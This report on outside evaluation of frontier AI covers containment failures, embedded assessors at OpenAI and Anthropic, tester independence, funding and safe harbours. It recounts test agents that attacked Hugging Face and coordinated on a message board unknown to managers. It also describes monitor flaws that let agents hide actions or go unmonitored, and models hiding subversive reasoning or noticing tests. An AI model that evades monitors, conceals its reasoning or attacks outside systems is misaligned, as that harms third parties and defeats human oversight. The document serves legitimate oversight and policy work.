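These accidents are a strong reason to improve containment, but a weak reason to deny outsiders access to models. The danger came from what the models could reach, and a tester does not increase it by reading internal documents or studying a model's probabilities. Turning off safeguards does increase the danger, and Anthropic says the safeguards on its public models would have blocked the behaviour. But developers' own staff also need to test models without safeguards, and the agents that attacked Hugging Face came from a test OpenAI was running itself.

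### What testers changed

AISI paused its highest-risk cyber tests. *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), published on 1 October, announced that AISI could resume most of its evaluations. It had tightened its controls on internet access, begun monitoring tests as they run, and reassessed how it designs them. Staff now have to justify internet access instead of granting it by default, and AISI is adding checks that a model can complete each task in the intended way. Setting up these tests correctly is still difficult. AISI's results from December included the router error in its Zero Energy network, although the shortcut this gave the models was inside the simulation.

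Irregular disabled the faulty test, expanded its manual review of what models do, and set up an internal team to challenge its assumptions about containment. It also plans to recheck the names in its scenarios before each run, since somebody may register a matching website after the test is written. According to Semafor, it has cut off internet access entirely for the models it tests. This is safer than AISI's narrower controls but makes the tests less realistic. Irregular has argued that internet access is sometimes essential, because real attackers use it.

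The developers changed their procedures too. Anthropic promised continuous monitoring of test records and closer checks on its contractors. It also temporarily halted some training, according to the OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026). OpenAI said it would review how it assesses outside testers' requests for internet access or weaker safeguards. It also said it would agree in advance when a test must stop and whom the tester must notify.

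Outsiders cannot easily check whether Irregular's fixes work. Critics told The Record that Irregular's account gave no dates, named no one responsible for the fixes, and offered no way to verify them. *AI testing contracts need a retrospective right*, a commentary in SC Media, points out that testing contracts usually cover a particular job and barely address the tester's underlying systems. It recommends that testers keep a record of every evaluation, so that if they discover a faulty setting three months later, they can tell each customer whether it affected that customer's tests.

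## Can outside testers be independent of the companies they test?

A developer can influence an outside tester by paying it, choosing it, or controlling what it sees or publishes. A tester that takes no money from a developer may still need the developer's permission to enter the building and publish what it found there.

The non-profit laboratory Transluce agreed in November 2026 to spend six weeks inside OpenAI, reviewing the company's own tests for behaviour such as deception and manipulation. *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out the terms. Transluce takes no payment, although OpenAI covers the computing costs and provides devices and a workspace. OpenAI must approve the staff Transluce sends. These staff can ask for more access during the review, and OpenAI decides whether to give it. Transluce has editorial control of its report, but OpenAI can request redactions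 of non-public information, and Transluce may not publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally.

The ban on publishing results about internal models is probably the most serious restriction. An internal model carried out most of the attack on Hugging Face. If Transluce found the same tendencies in a similar model, it could tell the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which receives the unredacted findings, but not the public. Transluce can at least disclose which requests for access OpenAI refused and whether the restrictions affected its conclusions.

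### Who controls what a test depends on?

*Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) separates control over a test's design from control over its resources. Whoever has "design authority" decides what to test, how to score it and how to present the findings. "Infrastructure authority" is control over the computing power, data, money and model access the test needs. The paper examines twelve African evaluation projects and three joint exercises by the international network of AI safety institutes, and finds four combinations of the two.

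| Pattern | Who designs the test? | Who controls the resources? | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extractive collaboration | Mostly others | Others | Kenya's AI Safety Institute |
| Dependent innovation | The evaluator | Others | AfroBench, a set of tests in African languages |
| Constrained independence | The evaluator | The evaluator, at least partly, but with limited means | Lelapa AI, a South African company |
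| Execution without design | Others | The evaluator | The EU's AI Office |

In a 2025 exercise on AI agents, Kenyan researchers wrote tasks about fraud, phishing and impersonation, and translated test data into Kiswahili. Singapore and the United Kingdom led the exercise, and the published record does not show Kenya running any of the models. The Kenyan researchers co-authored the report, but that does not mean they could have repeated the test on their own.

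The same distinction applies to testers of frontier models. A contractor that runs a developer's questions on the developer's servers controls neither the test design nor the resources. METR can design its own tests and pay its staff from grants, but it needs a developer's consent to study an unreleased model. AISI has public money and its own computers, but it could not test Mythos 5.1 in September. A researcher with an ordinary account can choose every question, but the company can close the account.

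In the African projects, evaluators who designed a test but did not control its resources never achieved more than partial independence. This result is partly built into the framework, because Adan and colleagues count an evaluator as independent only if it can keep testing new models and attack them without risking its access. Twelve projects are also a small sample. Still, it is plausible, as they argue, that a tester who will need a company's help again has a reason to be tactful, even if nobody at the company asks for a change.

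### What an embedded assessor would see

An embedded assessor works inside the developer's organisation, usually in its offices. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) argues that such assessors should have the same access as employees who do similar work, including live systems, internal documents and conversations with staff. It recommends that assessors start by examining how the company monitors its own AI agents, what restrains those agents, and whether its models behave as intended.

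In March 2026, one METR employee spent three weeks attacking part of the system that Anthropic uses to monitor its agents. The tester found that changing a single setting made the system misclassify an agent's activity, which was then much less likely to be monitored. A separate bug made the system ignore helper agents that other agents had started. METR called the first fault "highly non-obvious" to anyone who did not know Anthropic's infrastructure. Someone sending questions to Claude from outside would have had almost no chance of finding either fault.

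An assessor could test the restraints on agents by telling a capable model to break out of the isolated environment it normally runs in, then measuring how long the company takes to notice. Charnock and colleagues knew of no outsider who had tested a developer's restraints this way. Developers may resist because knowing the settings that contain an agent would also help a thief.

For the third subject, assessors need to see versions of a model saved during training. A model may begin to work against its instructions halfway through training, then learn to hide that reasoning or phrase it innocently, so the finished version looks harmless. During one stage of training for OpenAI's o3, the rate at which the model wrote that it might be in a test rose from 2% to over 20%. A tester who receives only the final model cannot see such a change or look for the part of the training that caused it.

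Charnock and colleagues recommend continuous assessment, with a detailed public report at least every three months. A developer that refuses a request for information should give the assessor a specific reason. The developer could redact sensitive details but not embarrassing conclusions, and the assessor could tell readers when a redaction mattered. Serious disagreements would go to the company's board or a similar body, and to a government if nothing else worked.

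They also list "exit clauses", which would let a developer withdraw before the assessor publishes, as a possible way to reassure nervous companies. These clauses would defeat much of the purpose of outside testing, since a company could wait to see whether the findings were bad and then leave. Companies do have reason to worry, though, because an assessor's notes could end up in court. A US court once ordered the bank Capital One to hand over a security consultant's report on a data breach. California is suing OpenAI over its internal testing, so OpenAI has good reason to consider this risk.

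### Inspectors in banks and nuclear plants

Outsiders already work on site in banks, nuclear plants, slaughterhouses and drug factories. The European Central Bank's inspectors get a lockable office in the bank they are examining and read-only access to its systems. The International Atomic Energy Agency sends inspectors to agreed points within nuclear facilities, and the host country's representatives may accompany them. The host country must consent to each inspector, partly to protect industrial secrets. This rule is a respectable precedent for OpenAI's insistence on approving assessors.

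The main difference between embedded AI assessors and bank examiners or nuclear inspectors is legal authority. In the United States, federal law gives examiners and inspectors the right to enter, while an embedded assessor enters under a contract that the company can decline to renew. Nuclear inspectors also look for known materials in declared places. An AI assessor may not know in advance which system will matter, so being limited to a fixed list of systems is a bigger handicap for the assessor.

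Supervisors who spend months inside a company can also start to see its problems as the company does, which economists call regulatory capture. They rely on its staff to explain things, get to know them, and may hope to work there. To limit this, American law bars certain senior bank examiners from taking paid work from a bank for one year after supervising it. California dropped a similar rule for AI auditors from its new law.

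Charnock and colleagues discuss such cooling-off periods mainly as a way to stop assessors from taking secrets to a competitor. A ban on joining the company under assessment would do more to prevent capture. *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends waiting periods in both directions, so a company's former employees would also have to wait before auditing it. Because so few people are qualified, this would shrink the pool of assessors for a year or so, but without it an engineer could assess a system they had recently helped build. Rotating assessors between companies would also help, though each newcomer would need time to learn the systems.

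### From the September pledges to OpenAI's agreements

On 12 September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said his company was "unilaterally committing" to hosting embedded evaluators indefinitely. Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same and give evaluators "employee-like access". Elon Musk of xAI and Satya Nadella of Microsoft expressed general support.

In a small pilot from 21 July to 11 August, METR and Redwood Research each sent one researcher to examine the system that monitors OpenAI's internal agents. This was separate from their inquiry into the Hugging Face attack. The researchers saw internal code and documents, spoke to some technical staff, and worked under escort on OpenAI's devices. According to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review*, they found a flaw that could have let agents hide hundreds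 of actions from the monitor. OpenAI says it has repaired every flaw affecting the safeguards it uses, but the two groups have not checked the repairs.

OpenAI received a 61-page report on this pilot, and the public got a broad summary. OpenAI could remove sensitive information from the summary, and METR and Redwood could not independently disclose what it had removed. They said they expected future evaluations to be more transparent.

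OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, announces agreements with four organisations and covers conflicts of interest, cooling-off periods and disputes. Mowshowitz (2026) quotes the announcement's description of the assessors' tasks in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

Apollo Research, which studies whether models deceive the people who control them, has the most detailed task. It will look for "subversion", a model's attempts to undermine the controls on itself or its successors. OpenAI wants it to assess four claims: that training did not reward subversion, that demanding tests do not bring it out, that no model has attempted it during internal use, and that the reasoning behind it would be detectable. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says six of its people will work inside OpenAI for four months. Apollo earlier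 helped stress-test OpenAI's training against such behaviour, so it knows the subject well but may sometimes have to judge methods it has already worked on.

Apollo will publish two reports, one on training and the other on the remaining claims. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence, but cannot ask for a removal simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how any redactions affect its conclusions. It cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can report the refusal.

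METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning (training that rewards a model for successful actions), including failures that OpenAI's own tests missed. METR sets its own priorities within that run and can examine saved versions of the model, transcripts and monitoring records. METR and OpenAI have also agreed in principle on another test of the monitoring system. According to Mother Jones, OpenAI conceded in a footnote that the work would be narrower than METR had proposed in October.

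Transluce's task is to find out whether OpenAI's own alignment tests are good enough. It expects to return in early 2027 for a fuller assessment.

Goodfire, which studies what happens inside a model as it works, differs from the others. It will help monitor and debug training runs, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, and will publish what it learns as the work proceeds. Mowshowitz rightly thinks this looks much like contract work. He also relays a report by The Information that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. The refusal counts in Goodfire's favour, but an assessor whose founders could one day sell it to the company it assesses has an unusually large conflict of interest.

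### Does this count as employee-like access?

Transluce says its access is "not comparable" to an employee's. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, complained that only two of the four organisations seemed able to talk to OpenAI's staff, and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that Apollo can talk freely only to employees whom OpenAI has approved. If anyone else approaches Apollo, it must inform OpenAI before any substantive conversation.

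OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for embedded assessments and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. Assessors can ask to speak to other employees and can use a procedure to seek official statements about things they have learned informally. Lama Ahmad, who now leads OpenAI's work on outside assurance, said that the assessors were getting deep access to some of the company's most sensitive tools and models. Their access is deeper than in most earlier outside tests.

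The limits on conversation are still a serious weakness. Before the Hugging Face attack, for instance, some OpenAI staff knew about the agents' message board, but the managers who needed to know did not. An assessor would most likely have heard about the board from an engineer over lunch or read about it in a chat channel. Under the current terms, that engineer would need OpenAI's approval before talking to the assessor, or Apollo would have to tell OpenAI that the engineer had approached it.

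OpenAI has also dismissed three employees, two of whom said they lost their jobs because of their contacts with evaluators. OpenAI said they had broken rules on sensitive information. Both explanations could be true, since an employee who reports a danger to an evaluator through an unapproved channel may break a confidentiality rule. Either way, other employees now have a reason to fear speaking to evaluators. An agreement could reduce that fear by letting any employee speak to an evaluator about safety in confidence, while still allowing the company to punish those who pass on secrets for other reasons.

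According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, OpenAI linked the assessments to its commitments under the White House Accord. Mowshowitz points out that the company did not mention Altman's much stronger pledge, and he worries that OpenAI is retreating from that pledge. The Accord calls for an outside auditor or evaluator of the company's controls, and these four agreements could plausibly meet that requirement without giving anyone employee-level access.

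Anthropic committed to a continuing arrangement, which is more than OpenAI's pilots provide. METR's visit in March is better evidence than that pledge of what Anthropic will tolerate, because METR found embarrassing faults and published them with sensitive details redacted. But a single tester looked at part of one system for three weeks. A continuing arrangement would have to cover many more systems, including any that Anthropic would rather not discuss.

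### Who should pay?

Charging developers is the simplest way to fund outside testing, and it puts the cost on the companies that create the risk. But a tester that depends on those fees has a reason not to upset its clients. *Frontier AI Auditing* proposes that testers disclose all their financial relationships and work on standard terms, so that companies cannot shop around for a lenient auditor. It also calls for urgent work on ways to pay auditors that would make them less dependent on the companies they examine.

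Evaluators funded by philanthropy do not need to charge the companies they test. METR has reported commitments of about $71 million over six months, and it took no payment for its inquiry into the Hugging Face attack. Adan and colleagues treat a grant as money the evaluator controls, because the donor cannot withdraw it at will during the funded period. They treat free credits from a technology company as only partly under the evaluator's control. By that standard, METR was less independent in the Hugging Face inquiry than the absence of a fee suggests, because it relied on free use of OpenAI's models to read the transcripts.

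Donors can have interests too. They may hold shares in AI companies, or care much more about runaway AI than about discrimination, and nobody elected them to decide which dangers deserve attention. Grants also run out, and a laboratory with little funding left will find it harder to refuse a bad contract from a developer.

Under a levy, developers would still fund the testing but would no longer choose their testers. Every large developer would pay a public body, which would appoint and pay the testers. If continuous examination cost $5 million a year per developer, in line with the rough estimates in *Frontier AI Auditing*, examining five developers would cost $25 million a year. An equal share would be 1% of revenue for a company at the Illinois audit threshold of $500 million and 0.01% for one with revenue of $50 billion, so a levy based on revenue would be fairer.

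Under a levy, a tester that published a damaging report would not lose its client, because the client would be the public body. The company could still obstruct the test by withholding access, so a levy would work best if testers also had a legal right to access. Collecting the levy would also require a law, and officials would have to resist pressure from companies when appointing testers.

Funding testers through general taxation removes their financial dependence on developers and suits tests that need classified knowledge. AISI is funded this way, but its experience with Mythos 5.1 shows that public funding does not guarantee access to models. Public testers also depend on ministers, who may want the same companies to invest in their country, and on budgets that a new government can cut. The NSA has a conflict of interest that developers did not create, because it is interested in using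 the models it tests.

Of these four, a levy best addresses both payment and choice. Philanthropy, however, already exists and doesn't need a legislature's approval.

### How much should readers trust an assessment?

Readers of an outside report need to know how much the testers had to rely on the company's word, so *Frontier AI Auditing* proposes four "AI Assurance Levels" (AALs). The access levels described earlier measure what a tester can do with a model, while assurance levels also cover the company that developed it.

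AAL-1 corresponds to the best current practice. The auditor relies heavily on information from the company and can draw conclusions mainly about a particular system. The proposal recommends this level as a starting point for all frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. At AAL-2, the auditor sees more non-public information, depends less on the company's statements and examines risks across the whole organisation. AAL-3 and AAL-4 go further in the same direction but are not yet feasible. At AAL-4, an auditor could rule out any deception by the company that would affect the result.

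The inquiry into the Hugging Face attack shows what moving up involves. The investigators partly checked OpenAI's search for transcripts by asking for more than the company first selected and estimating how much was still missing. If they had accepted the first set, they would have been trusting the company's search.

By this measure, the November agreements probably fall between the first two levels. The assessors will see far more than most outsiders have, but each will look at a limited subject, and OpenAI chose much of the material. A good result from Transluce would support a claim about the tests it reviewed, but not about how well OpenAI as a whole was managing its risks.

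*Frontier AI Auditing* also proposes that conclusions expire when the facts behind them change. A December finding about a monitoring system could be wrong by February if the company had since rewritten the software or given its agents new permissions. An auditor would list the conditions under which each conclusion holds, and automated checks would detect changes between the deeper reviews.

The proposal also recommends a non-profit body to oversee the auditors, modelled on the one that oversees the auditors of American public companies. The government would approve its standards, and the body could withdraw an auditor's accreditation. That would give auditors a reason to be strict even when a company was paying them. The co-authors include staff of METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which stand to gain work if companies adopt such audits. This interest makes their support for auditing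 less persuasive than their support for a body that could put them out of business.

### Testers whom no developer invited

A researcher with an ordinary account can attack a public model without a fee, office or contract, so uninvited testers have the most freedom to choose their questions. But a developer's terms of use may forbid such attacks, and Adan and colleagues note that researchers who probe models risk legal threats or losing their access. In 2024, Longpre and colleagues called for a safe harbour to protect these researchers.

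A safe harbour has to protect researchers from both lawsuits and account closures, since protection from only one is of little use. In return, researchers would have to test in good faith, avoid other people's data, and report serious faults to the developer before describing them in public.

OpenAI adopted part of this idea for people who look for security flaws. A 2023 version of its *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy* treated research that followed its rules as authorised under the main American law against hacking. OpenAI also promised not to bring claims under the copyright law against bypassing technical locks, and waived any terms of use that would interfere with the research. Researchers had to stay within the systems OpenAI listed, use their own test accounts, and stop if they came across private data.

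OpenAI also required researchers to keep their findings confidential until its security team authorised their release. It aimed to do this within 90 days but did not promise to, so it could protect a researcher from a lawsuit and still control what the public learned. The EU's code of practice is stronger here because it normally limits the delay, though it protects only testers whom the developer has accepted. Neither protects researchers who attack a model without permission and publish when they choose.

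Developers have a reasonable objection to going further. One of their defences against misuse is to ban users who keep asking for dangerous things, and a good tester's requests look like an attacker's. If claiming good faith were enough to keep an account open, attackers would claim it too. Researchers could register before they begin, but a developer that ran the register could leave out its critics. A university or public body could instead vet researchers and give them accounts that the developer agreed not to close without a reason. The developer would know that a test was under way but could not choose who carried it out.

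Another objection to a safe harbour is that testing can harm third parties. In July, invited testers with professional staff accidentally let models attack real organisations. A safe harbour that excused every consequence of a test would leave the victims of such an accident with nobody to sue. *Frontier AI Auditing* therefore recommends "targeted" protection that avoids a gap in liability and applies only to testers who follow established good practice. A developer can waive its own claims without waiving those of a hospital whose network was disrupted by a test. It is harder to define good practice strictly enough to prevent accidents but not so strictly that only large laboratories can comply.

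Safe harbours also affect how many faults reach a developer. Researchers who report a forbidden test under their own names admit to breaking the rules. Anonymous reporting avoids this, but few of the systems that Longpre, Zhu and colleagues compared allow it. More anonymous channels would help cautious researchers immediately, though a company can't easily ask an anonymous reporter how to reproduce a fault. A researcher with legal protection could answer the company's questions and retest the repair.
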